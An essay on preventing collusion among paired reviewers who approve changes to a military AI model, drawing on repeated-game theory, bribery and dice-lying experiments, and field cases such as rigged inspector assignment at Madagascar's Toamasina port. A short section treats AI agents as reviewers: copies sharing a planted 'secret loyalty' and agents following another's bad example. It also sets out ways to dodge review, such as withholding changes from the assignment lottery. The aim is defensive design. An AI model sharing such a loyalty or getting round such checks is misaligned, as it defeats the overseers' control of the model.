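A fixed rota does better than a lottery here because it never reunites partners quickly, as a lottery sometimes does. If each reviewer works with everyone else once before working with anyone again, the deal already fails in a pool of 12. But a faction can also see from the rota exactly when two of its members will be on duty together.

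### When the group remembers

The calculation changes if everyone learns who cheated. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) proves that a community whose members keep changing partners can sustain any mutually beneficial arrangement if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a membership, and the community updates the labels systematically. In the example, a cheater would then lose 2 in every later round, a total of 18, regardless of the size of the pool.

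A ring doesn't need to include the whole pool. Suppose that eight of the 40 reviewers trade favors and tell each other about cheats. A member's next partner belongs to the ring with probability 7/39, so a member who cheats loses about 18 × 7/39 = 3.2, still well above the gain of 1. Even a ring of four could deter its members from cheating.

Kandori also showed that colluders can sometimes sustain a deal without knowing who their partners are. Pei (2023) describes the strategy, known as contagion, in *Lecture 16*. Each reviewer helps until a partner fails to help, then refuses everyone from then on. If one reviewer in a pool of 40 cheated, nearly everyone would be refusing to help within about eight rounds. A reviewer who kept cheating would earn roughly 12 in total, compared with 20 for helping forever.

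Contagion is a fragile way to sustain a conspiracy, because one mistake or one honest refusal eventually ends all cooperation. People may also hesitate to pass the punishment on, since helping the next partner slows the collapse. Kandori solved this by assuming that players lose a lot when they help a cheater, but Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the group grows. In 1994, Glenn Ellison added occasional amnesties, after which everyone starts helping again. With amnesties, sufficiently patient players can cooperate whatever the payoffs, and small accidental lapses do little damage. Players who always refuse are a harder problem, because an amnesty is pointless if people expect many refusals to continue.

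Most reviewers in a real pool are presumably honest and will always refuse to collude, so anonymous contagion would collapse quickly. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) argues that even slight uncertainty about what other people are like has this effect. Groups then need sanctions aimed at particular people, which require a lot of information and communication. This helps a program's security staff, because a ring that keeps track of its members has to talk about them, and someone may notice.

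### Deals between strangers

Besides simulating a conference, Xing and Brian modeled why strangers would trade favorable reviews. In the model's four stages, a reviewer posts an invitation, the two partners tell each other which papers are theirs, each bids to review the other's paper, and each writes a favorable review if assigned to it.

If we reason backwards from the last step, the whole arrangement should collapse. A colluder who already has the partner's paper must decide whether to inflate the review. Inflating it takes effort, risks a penalty and does nothing for the colluder's own paper, because the partner decides separately how to review that one. Both therefore write honest reviews. Since both expect this, bidding on each other's papers wastes a bid, revealing a paper is a risk with no benefit, and nobody should post an invitation to collude. The argument holds however much an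 acceptance is worth.

Yet people do post invitations, which Xing and Brian attribute to enforcement. Authors always see the reviews of their own papers, so they know whether an assigned partner delivered. Major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, which gives partners a reason to keep their word, and members of the online groups remember who broke it. Under these conditions the deal can last if each round is worth at least *w*/*g* of the one before, where *w* is the expected loss from keeping the bargain for one round and *g* is the expected gain when the partner keeps it. For the favors in the earlier example, the threshold is 1/3, the same as for a fixed pair.

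The threshold for sustaining collusion falls when colluding takes less effort. Xing and Brian simulated 20,000 potential colluders and assumed that the effort of writing a convincing favorable review by hand equals 40 percent of the review's value to its recipient. Under that assumption, 68 percent of them could sustain collusion. The share rose to 92 percent when they assumed that a language model cut the effort to 8 percent of the review's value. A reviewer who must write a technical justification for approving a bad change could also use a language model to save effort.

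Random assignment makes the deal harder to enforce, because a partner who never bid looks the same as one who bid and lost. The colluders can agree to break off after a certain number of rounds without an assignment. In the earlier example, with rounds discounted at 0.9, a limit above ten would make it worthwhile to stop bidding and keep accepting the partner's favors without returning them. Suppose the colluders also want no more than a 5 percent chance of dropping a partner who kept bidding. If a bid succeeds 30 percent of the time, a limit of nine or ten rounds meets both conditions. If randomization cuts the success rate to 10 percent, the second condition requires a limit of at least 29 rounds, so no limit meets both.

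In a military program that assigns every review at random, reviewers have no bids to promise each other. The same uncertainty about whether a deal was kept could still be useful at the approval stage. If engineers learn only that a pair refused their change, and not who was in the pair or how each person voted, a colluder can't tell whether a friend broke the deal or never saw the change. Security staff would still need the full record, and engineers would find it harder to ask about a refusal.

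### Reviewers who want the same outcome

In all of these models, a colluder gives something up now and relies on someone else for the benefit. A member of a faction doesn't have that problem. If a change would make a drone spare vehicles with the faction's marking, approving it directly helps bring about what the member wants.

This removes most of rotation's effect. Xing and Brian's argument fails at its last stage, because approving a change is no longer purely a loss to the reviewer. The repeated game also becomes irrelevant, because two members of the faction who will never meet again can still approve the same change. The size of the pool and the length of their acquaintance therefore don't matter. Collusion depends on whether both reviewers belong to the faction, and so on how the program chooses the pair.

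The prisoner's dilemma also changes. Bribes have to share out a single stake, but two people can both get the full benefit of a cause. Keep the reward and the penalty at 6, and suppose that each faction member values a harmful change at 20. If the partner approves it, approving is worth 20 and reporting is worth 6. If the partner reports it, approving costs 6 and reporting is worth 0. Each member now wants to do whatever the other does, so approving the change together is stable. Writing *v* for the value of the change, *R* for the reward and *P* for the penalty, a member should approve only if the chance that the partner also belongs to the faction is above

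*P* / (*v* − *R* + *P*),

which is 30 percent here. When eight of 40 reviewers are members, a random partner is one of them only 18 percent of the time. A cautious member who doesn't know the partner would therefore refuse. If members know each other and can see who their partner is, that protection disappears, which is a reason to have reviewers decide before they learn who else is reviewing the change. Raising the penalty to 100 raises the threshold to 88 percent, but only for people whom punishment deters. The policemen who shot Indira Gandhi at her own gate can hardly have expected to escape it.

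Real groups often combine loyalty with enforcement, and outsiders may overestimate the loyalty. Wolitzky describes experiments in Kampala, Uganda, in which people gave substantially more money to members of their own ethnic group than to others when the recipient could see who was giving, but no more when the recipient couldn't. Wolitzky takes this as evidence that fear of punishment, more than shared preferences, explains the extra generosity. Sharing small sums within an ethnic group is very different from conspiring to commit sabotage, but some military factions may also depend on members watching each other, and rotation could weaken those.

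Even committed conspirators have to find each other, and the person they approach may report them, which in a military program could mean a long prison sentence. Xing and Brian calculate when approaching someone is worth the risk. If *L* is the loss from being reported and *W* is the value of a genuine partnership, the chance that the other person is a genuine partner must be at least *L*/(*W* + *L*). A conspirator who approached a random colleague in the pool of 40 would have an 18 percent chance of finding a genuine partner, so the partnership would have to be worth more than four and a half times the loss.

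This is a real obstacle to a faction that recruits inside the pool, but conspirators rarely approach colleagues at random. Someone who is 90 percent sure of an old friend has reason to take the risk if the partnership is worth more than a ninth of what they would lose by being wrong. A faction may also form before its members join the program, or a commander may post them there together.

Security staff could submit fake harmful changes and see who approves them. This would make it riskier for members to avoid all contact and simply approve changes they recognize as useful, since any of those changes could be a test. Honest reviewers also miss things, so staff would need to see several such approvals to tell a disloyal reviewer from a careless one.

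## Laboratory experiments on rotation, paired decisions and similarity

Economists have tested parts of this theory by having volunteers play bribery games on computers. Most of the volunteers are students, the sums are small, and the instructions often avoid words such as "bribe".

### Changing partners in a bribery game

In 1998 the German government issued a directive to rotate staff regularly in sensitive parts of its administration. There was no clear evidence that rotation would reduce bribery, so Abbink tested it on students in Bonn in *Staff Rotation* (1999). In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could send up to 9 "talers" to a player acting as an official. An official who accepted the money received three times the amount and then made a decision. An honest decision earned each player 36 talers, while a corrupt one earned the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers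 from each of the 16 other people in the session. Each accepted bribe also had a 0.3 percent chance of being discovered, in which case both players lost everything they had earned so far.

If the firm paid 6 talers and the official made the corrupt decision, both ended the round with 48. But once paid, the official could earn more in that round by keeping the money and deciding honestly, so the firm had to trust the official not to do that.

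Eighteen pairs stayed together for all 30 rounds, while another 54 people changed partners at random every round. Rotation cut the average bribe from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of corrupt decisions from 43.3 percent to 14.3 percent. Under rotation, officials rejected bribes about as often as in fixed pairs, but they were less likely to do anything in return. Abbink reached the same conclusion in the journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004).

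The rotating players drew their partners from a group of only three, but Abbink hid this from them. People who recognized each other could easily sustain a deal in such a small group, because the same two would meet every third round on average. These players could not tell whom they were facing, so the experiment measured the effect of an unidentifiable partner as much as the effect of rotation. Abbink notes that real offices can't provide that anonymity. Forty cleared reviewers who share a building would know each other, so rotation would probably do less to prevent collusion among them.

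Later experiments disagree about whose behavior rotation changes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning any bribe they took. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. A security office that judged rotation by the number of attempted bribes would have wrongly concluded that rotation had failed.

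Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, ran a bribery game in both countries. Officials in both reciprocated bribes less often when partners changed. German firms seemed to expect this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, but Chinese firms did not reduce their bribes significantly. Rotation therefore looks more dependable in its effect on officials than on bribers, which is reassuring for a review system because reviewers are in the officials' position.

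Emissions trading, like a model pipeline, has several checkers. Companies need permits for their pollution and can save money by under-reporting it. Shen, Betz and colleagues (2020) turned this into a three-player game in *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors*. A firm could file a false report and offer a verifier a bribe to pass it, and the two could talk in a chat window. An official then decided whether to check the report. Checking cost the official half the usual pay for the round, but exposing a false report brought a reward.

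*Can staff-rotation of verifiers and local regulators improve truthful reporting* (Shen, Betz and Ortmann, 2014), an early presentation of the experiment, lists 198 participants. Rotating both the verifier and the official made firms and verifiers significantly more truthful, but rotating only one of them did not. No form of rotation significantly changed the officials' behavior.

The effects of full and partial rotation may differ less than they appear to. In the 2014 analysis, rotating only the official did seem to reduce successful under-reporting, and each kind of partial rotation involved only five groups of nine people, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Still, a program that rotates only one reviewer in each pair should not count on the full effect.

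All four experiments separate a person who wants a favor from a person who can grant it. The equivalent in a military AI program would be sending an engineer's changes to different reviewers each time. None of the experiments compared co-reviewers who stayed together with co-reviewers who changed partners. The repeated-game argument for breaking up pairs applies to two co-reviewers as well as to an engineer and a reviewer, but these experiments support it only for the engineer and the reviewer.

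### Giving a second official a veto

German administrators call the two-person rule the four-eyes principle. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested whether it reduces bribery, using a game with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the briber a service. The service gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders.

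In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two officials had to agree. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. After that, the honest choice prevailed unless both wanted the corrupt one.

Each official therefore had a veto. The share of possible deals that succeeded rose from 25 percent with one official to 47 percent with two who each received the full bribe. When the two had to split the bribe, 42 percent succeeded. If the two had decided independently, adding a second official could not have increased the number of corrupt deals for a bribe of a given size.

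Schikora read the messages and concluded that arguments about profit had crowded out concern for others. Pairs also responded more to the size of the bribe than lone officials did. They were more likely to complete a deal when the bribe was above 5 units, and if anything less likely when it was below.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people become less honest in pairs. Schikora counted a deal as failed if the official either refused the bribe or kept it and did nothing, so some of the lone officials' failures were presumably due to greed. The same people played together for ten rounds, and pairs may have been better at seeing that a briber who got the favor would pay again. For someone trying to corrupt a review process, a pair that reliably returns the favor is more useful than a single reviewer who might take the money and still refuse the change.

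Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found a similar pattern in China and Germany. The replication file, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students. Groups made more corrupt decisions than individuals, both when offering bribes and when taking them, except for German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone. All-female groups were the most honest in Germany, while in China mixed groups were more corrupt than single-sex groups. These differences make it risky to predict how a pair of officers in a particular army would behave.

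By contrast, an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch found that requiring two bribers to agree before a bribe could go ahead reduced bribes when the game was repeated, though it made no difference in a single round. Horten (2018) points out in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* that these bribers could not talk to each other, whereas the group members in the other two experiments could.

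In a seminar paper at the University of Passau, Horten tested whether talking was the reason, using 177 participants. A firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and the deal went through only if both accepted. Only some pairs could chat for 30 seconds before deciding.

| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Each official's rate of acceptance | 50% | 52% |
| Both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Both refused | 25% | 38% |
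| They disagreed | 50% | 21% |

Chatting hardly changed how often each official accepted a bribe, but it made the two far more likely to make the same decision. Without chat, both accepted a quarter of the time, as expected if each decided independently and accepted half the time. With chat, the correlation between their decisions rose from zero to nearly 0.6. A two-person rule needs this correlation to be low.

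The stakes were very low. Participants got snacks instead of money, and the harm to society was a blank sheet of paper that the experimenter tore up for each corrupt deal. The result is still a good reason to have reviewers record a decision before they discuss a change. Discussion can also help honest reviewers by revealing a flaw that one of them missed, so a program could allow it after both have recorded their first decisions, and keep those decisions on file.

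### Lying in pairs

Two reviewers can also cheat together without anyone bribing them. Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied this with dice in *The collaborative roots of corruption*. Player A rolls a die in private and reports a number. Player B sees the report, rolls in private and reports a number too. If the numbers match, each player earns that many euros, and otherwise neither earns anything. Honest players would match in one round out of six, or about 17 percent of the time.

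The 20 pairs who played by these rules reported matches in 81.5 percent of their rounds. Another 36 people played both roles alone and reported matches in 55 percent. People therefore lied often when they played alone and more often when they had a partner.

Half of the B players reported a match in all 20 rounds, which almost never happens by chance. Five A players reported a six every time, and each of their partners reported 20 matches. In the other 15 pairs, only five B players reported a match every time. A long run of sixes apparently works as an unspoken invitation to collude. A reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved an obviously flawed change might take the approval as a similar invitation, so the first decision should stay hidden until the second reviewer has decided.

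Reported matches fell to 41.5 percent when B earned a flat €1 per round whatever the dice showed, and paying A a flat amount instead had much the same effect. Two reviewers whose promotions depend on their team finishing a model on time are closer to the pairs who shared the winnings. Choosing just one reviewer from outside the team might help.

The B players on flat pay still reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would have, although they gained nothing and helped only their partners. This is as close as any of the experiments on pairs comes to a reviewer who approves a change for somebody else's cause, but helping a partner is still far from the conviction that holds a political faction together.

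One objection is that the stakes were small. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* explains that the computer paid players for only one randomly chosen round, so lying could earn a person at most €6. Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main comparison in Britain with 236 people and found that doubling the payoffs did not change how often people lied. This is somewhat reassuring, but £12 is still trivial compared with what a faction might gain from a military model, or what its members might lose if caught. Adding a guaranteed £2 to every payoff seemed to reduce lying among pairs who shared the winnings, but the evidence for this was weak.

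Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Cost-free charity* mentions a replication by Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, that found a similar but smaller effect. Wouda and colleagues stress how much the setting matters. *Collaborative Dishonesty* reports that children who rolled dice for stickers also cheated more when both partners benefited.

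Partners may lie more because each person feels less responsible for a joint act, though the reason is harder to establish. In *Partners in Crime* (Behnk, Hao and Reuben, 2017), people sent messages to another player, and two senders acting together were willing to behave more antisocially than one acting alone. In *Easier Together* (2024), people were more willing to take part in bribery, which needs a partner, than in embezzlement, which doesn't, although the games were designed to have the same outcomes. If shared responsibility is the reason, a joint signature from "the review team" is worse than having two reviewers each sign and justify their signature separately.

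Another possible explanation is that people lie out of commitment to their partner. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven large preregistered studies that found no credible evidence for this. Feeling committed to another person made too little difference to matter in practice. Asking people for a written promise to be honest reduced cheating slightly. Together with the dice experiments, these results suggest that shared winnings and a partner's example may matter more than the bond itself, at least among people who have just met. They don't establish whether the same is true of officers who have served together for ten years.

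In *Corrupt Collaboration Around the Globe*, Weisel, Ludwig and colleagues tested about 11,500 people in 20 countries. People who cheated alone were more likely to cheat with a partner, while those with a more cooperative disposition were less likely to. A program would therefore probably be wrong to avoid hiring good team players for fear of collusion.

People were more likely to be honest alone and then dishonest with a partner in countries with more political fraud, tax evasion and corruption. Testing reviewers' honesty one at a time could miss this, because someone who passes alone may still go along with a dishonest colleague.

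### Partners who feel alike

Requiring reviewers to come from different organizations should make them less alike, and similarity seems to affect cheating. In *Similarity increases collaborative cheating* (2020), Irlenbusch, Mussweiler and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,080 people in which cheating hurt others. They encouraged some participants to feel similar to other people in the game and some to feel different. Feeling similar to a partner tended to increase cheating when the setting drew attention to the partner, but feeling similar to the people who would suffer tended to reduce it when the setting drew attention to them.

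Their participants also cheated more under a code of conduct that emphasized similarity to the firm's employees than under one that emphasized similarity to other members of society. Armed forces work hard to make their members feel alike, for good reasons. In a review pool, that feeling could make it easier for two people to approve something that harms outsiders. Rewriting the reviewers' code to emphasize the people a model could harm would take very little time or money, so it seems worth trying even on modest evidence.

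This gives some support to pairing reviewers from different organizations, but a feeling of similarity that an experimenter creates within minutes is much weaker than the bond of a shared regiment or religion, so real loyalties might have a far larger effect. Reviewers from different services can also be alike in other ways. An army officer and a navy officer from the same town and political movement may feel closer to each other than two strangers from the same service.

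### AI agents as reviewers

A program short of people with security clearances may want to give one or both reviews to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. The bribery and dice experiments all used people, so they are only weak evidence of how agents would behave. An agent might follow another agent's bad example, as some of the dice players seem to have done. Hiding each reviewer's decision from the other until both have decided would be an easy precaution.

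A second review by a copy of the same model may add almost nothing, because both copies have the same weights and a change that fools one will probably fool the other. If someone has given the model a secret loyalty, both copies have it, so choosing copies at random or rotating them often makes no difference. Using models from different developers should help against a loyalty that one developer's staff planted. It may help less against ordinary mistakes, because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

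## Field studies of inspectors, auditors and bank examiners

Unlike laboratory volunteers, customs inspectors, auditors and bank examiners have careers to protect, and they often know the people they check. Governments assign some of them at random, rotate some, and sometimes have two organizations share the checking. Studying them is a better way than a laboratory experiment to learn how people get around a rule when they have years to try.

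### A rigged lottery at Madagascar's main port

More than half of Madagascar's non-oil imports pass through the port of Toamasina. In a typical half-year, about 46 regular customs brokers file import declarations there for importers, and about 16 inspectors decide whether the declared values are accurate and how much tax is due. Each inspector oversees about 1.3 percent of the country's tax revenue. The town is small, brokers and inspectors socialize with each other, and many brokers are former customs officials.

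*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a port followed its rule for assigning inspectors. To stop brokers from choosing friendly inspectors, the customs computer was supposed to send each new declaration to whichever inspector on duty had the fewest waiting. This made assignment effectively random, with faster inspectors more likely to be chosen.

If assignment is random, an inspector's share of any one broker's declarations should be close to that inspector's share of all declarations. Writing *x* for the number of a broker's declarations that the inspector handled, *n* for the broker's total and *p* for the inspector's share of everything, the excess is

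*x*/*n* − *p*.

If an inspector handles a sixteenth of all declarations and a broker files 173 in half a year, which was the average, the inspector should get about 11 of them under random assignment. The chance of getting 30 or more is less than one in a million. Chalendard and colleagues simulated thousands of lotteries to decide how large an excess had to be to show that an inspector and a broker were paired too often.

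Between January 2015 and November 2017, such pairs handled 10.3 percent of declarations. A second method, which allowed for work schedules and types of goods, gave 10.1 percent. Some of these declarations must have reached the inspector by chance, because the method can identify suspicious pairs but can't tell which of their declarations are suspicious. As expected, the test flagged little where nobody had much reason to cheat. It flagged none of the untaxed imports and 1 percent of imports by trusted traders, whose goods the inspectors didn't check.

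When an inspector's share of a broker's declarations was ten percentage points above the expected share, clearance took about 20 percent less time. The inspector was also 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, a big difference given an average rate of 8 percent. Declarations handled by pairs matched more often than expected carried higher taxes than others, and their prices looked too low even before an inspector saw them. These patterns don't prove corruption and could also arise because people who deal with each other often learn whom to trust. But the patterns barely changed when the researchers allowed for how many declarations the pair had handled before.

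Most of the rigging seems to have happened in the customs IT department. Nobody observed bribes being paid, but an outside auditor noticed that staff there used the system's administrator account several times a day, although such accounts are normally needed only a few times a year. The auditor noticed long queues too, outside the office of the head of IT, who had no ordinary reason to see clients. The port manager could also reassign declarations by hand, for instance when an inspector was ill. These reassignments made the suspicious pairings more common, whereas random ones would have made them less common.

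Chalendard and colleagues estimate that without the excess pairings the port would have collected 26 percent more tax on each affected declaration and 3 percent more overall. The journal version, *Corruption in Customs* (2023), gives the same overall figure. Both estimates depend on assumptions about the goods' true value and exclude any deals between brokers and inspectors who were paired by chance.

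In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55 percent of the losses. Inspectors responsible for the largest losses tended to collect more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because they had arranged to receive the most valuable declarations. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* says this made them harder to catch. A military program that rewarded reviewers for handling many important changes quickly could end up promoting the same kind of person.

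### When an outsider ran the lottery

After the head of customs saw an early draft of the study, the service sanctioned several inspectors and suspended the head of IT. It also transferred the random assignment of inspectors to GasyNet, a contractor outside customs, which began using its own software for this on 18 November 2017. The over-frequent pairings then almost disappeared.

About four months later they returned. Customs IT staff had found a way to switch off the automatic messages notifying GasyNet of each new declaration. Declarations filed while the messages were off never entered the lottery. In the year after the reform, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2 percent, bypassed it. Some came from brokers who just happened to file while the messages were off, but the withheld declarations went disproportionately to inspectors whom the same brokers had favored before the reform.

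The lottery worked for every declaration that reached it. Unusually frequent pairings were rare among those declarations, and the few that occurred did not lead to lenient treatment. But the conspirators needed only a small fraction of the traffic. On declarations that were withheld from the lottery and reached a favored inspector, the port should have collected more than twice as much tax as it did. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the port lost 2.6 percent of its revenue overall in this period, down only slightly from 3 percent in the years before. The figures are rough, and there was no port without the reform for comparison, but they suggest that the ring recovered most of its income.

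Control over reviewer assignment is an attractive target in a military program too. A faction that controls the assignment software can choose both reviewers whenever it likes. If another organization runs the lottery, the faction can no longer do this and would have to find a way to keep changes out of the lottery.

GasyNet's staff identified the withheld declarations by comparing the declarations they had assigned with those that had cleared customs. A program can likewise compare the changes randomly assigned to reviewers with the changes that reached the model. The list of changes that reached the model has to come from the model's own files, because a list from the office that forwards changes would omit any that the office had withheld. The comparison also has to start early. At Toamasina, the bypass was discovered only in November 2018, some eight months after it began.

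Looking for pairs that meet too often is less promising than comparing the two lists, which can expose a single bypassed draw. Members of the ring in Toamasina had to meet repeatedly because they wanted a steady income, whereas a faction may need only one approval. If a pool of 40 people working in pairs reviews 1,000 changes a year, each of the 780 possible pairs should meet about 1.3 times on average. In a fair lottery, one or two pairs would meet six times or more, so a faction that rigged five draws for the same two members would probably not stand out. A pair that met nine times would be suspicious, because a fair lottery produces such a pair in fewer than one year in a hundred.

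Chalendard and colleagues point out that the method would also miss corruption if every inspector took bribes on the same terms, because brokers wouldn't care which inspector they got and the assignments would look random. Assignment records can therefore reveal a faction that is trying to capture a review process, but not one that already controls every reviewer.

The customs managers who changed the system faced strikes, personal threats and pressure from politically connected firms that had lost their privileges. They kept going partly because the finance ministry backed them. The managers of a military program could not count on similar backing if the faction had allies among the defense ministry's leaders.

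### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, a 1996 court order required each of the most polluting plants to hire and pay an auditor to measure its pollution every year. The audit firm visited the plant in three seasons and sent its readings to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement.

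The old system already included a form of rotation, since no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. These rules did little good. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. Auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Among plants that stayed under the old system, 73 percent of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the legal limit, and 7 percent were above it. Independent technicians who repeated the measurements found 19 percent just below the limit and 59 percent above it.

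Each plant chose its own auditor, so it could replace a strict firm with a lenient one at any time. Limiting an auditor to three years with the same plant doesn't help when every available replacement wants a reputation for leniency.

The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly assigned auditors to about half of them. A central fund paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, which is called back-checking. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

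Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants covered by the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the result. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants covered by the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mainly because the worst polluters had cut back. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

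The experiment doesn't show how much the random assignment achieved by itself, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four parts separately. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. Without checks, auditors could take the higher fee and a bribe as well. Checks would be weak if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would keep getting business. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

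Some evidence suggests that both pay and checks affected reporting. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy began to affect pay. Firms that had recently been back-checked also seemed to report more accurately at plants under the old system, where they had not expected a back-check. Neither comparison was randomized, so other changes at the time may have contributed.

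Reviewers need adequate time, just as auditors need an adequate fee. If they have ten minutes for a change that needs a day, random assignment won't stop them from signing without reading. The engineer's own department shouldn't control the reviewers' pay or promotion. A program could also copy the back-checks by sending a random fifth of approved changes to a second pair of reviewers. If a faction got five harmful changes through the first review, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one was reviewed again. For a single change the chance is only 20 percent, so the most dangerous kinds of change would need a second review every time.

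Back-checks worked in Gujarat partly because pollution is measurable, so two technicians with the same equipment will get roughly the same answer. But a second reviewer of an AI system may miss a well-hidden secret loyalty just as the first did. The Gujarat auditors also cheated for money, so rules that made honesty pay better could change their behavior more easily than that of a committed faction.

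### Moving customs officers between posts

Many customs services rotate their staff. In 2003 the members of the World Customs Organization endorsed rotation and the random allocation of inspections in a declaration on integrity. By 2016, 13 of 20 countries that reported to a G20 working group were rotating customs staff. The most common interval in the European Union is five years, but some Ukrainian anti-corruption units changed their whole staff every month.

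There is little evidence from outside the laboratory that rotating staff prevents corruption. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a literature review from an anti-corruption research center, found few attempts to measure the effect. The most striking success comes from Moldova, whose customs service moved 168 people in the second half of 2002. After it replaced 80 percent of the staff at its office in Cahul, the office collected more revenue in one week than in the whole previous month. The service reported this result itself, and one week is a short time. Moving most of an office at once also warns everyone that headquarters is watching, so the crackdown may have contributed as much to the improvement as the change of staff.

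In Kenya, 70 percent of 107 customs workers agreed that rotation had increased revenue, and 11 percent disagreed. Their opinions are some evidence, since they knew the job, but they don't show how much revenue changed or why.

Rotation failed elsewhere. In Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks were strong enough to adapt quickly when officials moved to new border crossings. In one customs division in Shenzhen, China, several rounds of rotation didn't stop the bribery because the division had copied practices that already existed in other divisions. A new arrival in such a service doesn't need to build a corrupt relationship from scratch, because colleagues already know the terms.

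Intermediaries can also defeat rotation. U4 describes an economic model by Bayar in which rotating officials sometimes increases corruption, because clients who lose their contacts turn to intermediaries. The customs brokers at Toamasina had a similar role. Most importers worked with just one broker, who knew the inspectors. In a military AI program, a contractor's liaison officer or a long-serving administrator might know every reviewer in the pool, however often they move, and rotation would make that person more useful to a faction.

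Data from Madagascar offer some support for limiting how long people stay. New inspectors handled fewer suspicious declarations than established ones, even after Chalendard and colleagues controlled for age. This may be because corrupt relationships take time to build, or because inspectors who profit from a post work harder to keep it. In the second case, rotation would still help, by removing those inspectors from the post.

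It also matters which officials have to rotate. Poland and Bulgaria exempted senior border officials from rotation, while Estonia and Lithuania required it only of senior ones. Exempting senior officials leaves the common superior in place while everyone below changes. Some European agencies also transferred officials as punishment for minor corruption, which separates offenders from their old partners but gives them new ones. A review pool shouldn't do this, because the new partner would have no way of knowing why the person had been transferred.

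### Two agencies examining the same bank

Both a state banking department and a federal agency supervise each state-chartered bank in the United States. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many smaller, healthy banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. They apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). The timetable determines which agency comes next, so a bank in difficulty can't choose the more lenient one. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how state and federal examiners rate the same bank.

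Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal decisions. Federal and state examiners differed most when scoring the quality of a bank's management, which probably leaves the most room for judgment.

Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as the reason state examiners were more lenient. Examiners in the more lenient states were less likely than others to move on to jobs in finance, the opposite of what we would expect if they were doing favors for future employers. State departments that spent more on training were closer to the federal standard. The local economy mattered most, and the gap between the agencies was about 50 percent wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher. State examiners seem to have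 gone easier on banks when a harsh rating might cost local jobs and loans.

This matters for cross-organization pairing because it involves a loyalty that examiners shared without being bribed. Two state examiners would both have felt it, and a federal examiner presumably felt it less. Similarly, an army reviewer who belongs to no faction might still be lenient about a change that an important army operation needs, and a reviewer from another agency would have less reason to be.

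In this case, the stricter examiners' judgments seem to have been justified. Banks that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners were more likely to end up in serious trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap between the ratings was associated with a 40 percent higher risk. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. Lenient supervision may have caused some of this by delaying repairs, although these comparisons can't prove it. New lending grew no more slowly under federal examiners, so their strictness did no obvious short-term harm.

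Alternating reviewers are a weaker check than reviewers who act together. Before the alternation began, both agencies oversaw a bank at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks that switched to alternation with similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed, and found that ratings became more lenient after the switch. Their explanation assumes that the stricter agency's view had prevailed while both were involved. A two-person rule works the same way, because either reviewer can block a change. If the army reviewed all changes one month and the navy reviewed them the next, an army faction could get a change approved by waiting for the army's month.

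A fixed timetable also helps the people under review prepare. Banks began to adjust their reported profits, expenses and bad loans in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. This made their books more accurate at the time, but it shows how readily an organization changes its behavior when it knows who will examine it.

The American system is also weak because banks can choose their regulator. The timetable binds a bank only while it keeps its charter, and a new charter can bring a new regulator. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its charter in 2007 and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision. Its previous regulators had been paying closer attention to its property appraisals and disapproved of a risky kind of mortgage. If several outside agencies can supply the second reviewer for a military model, neither the engineers nor their commander should choose the agency.

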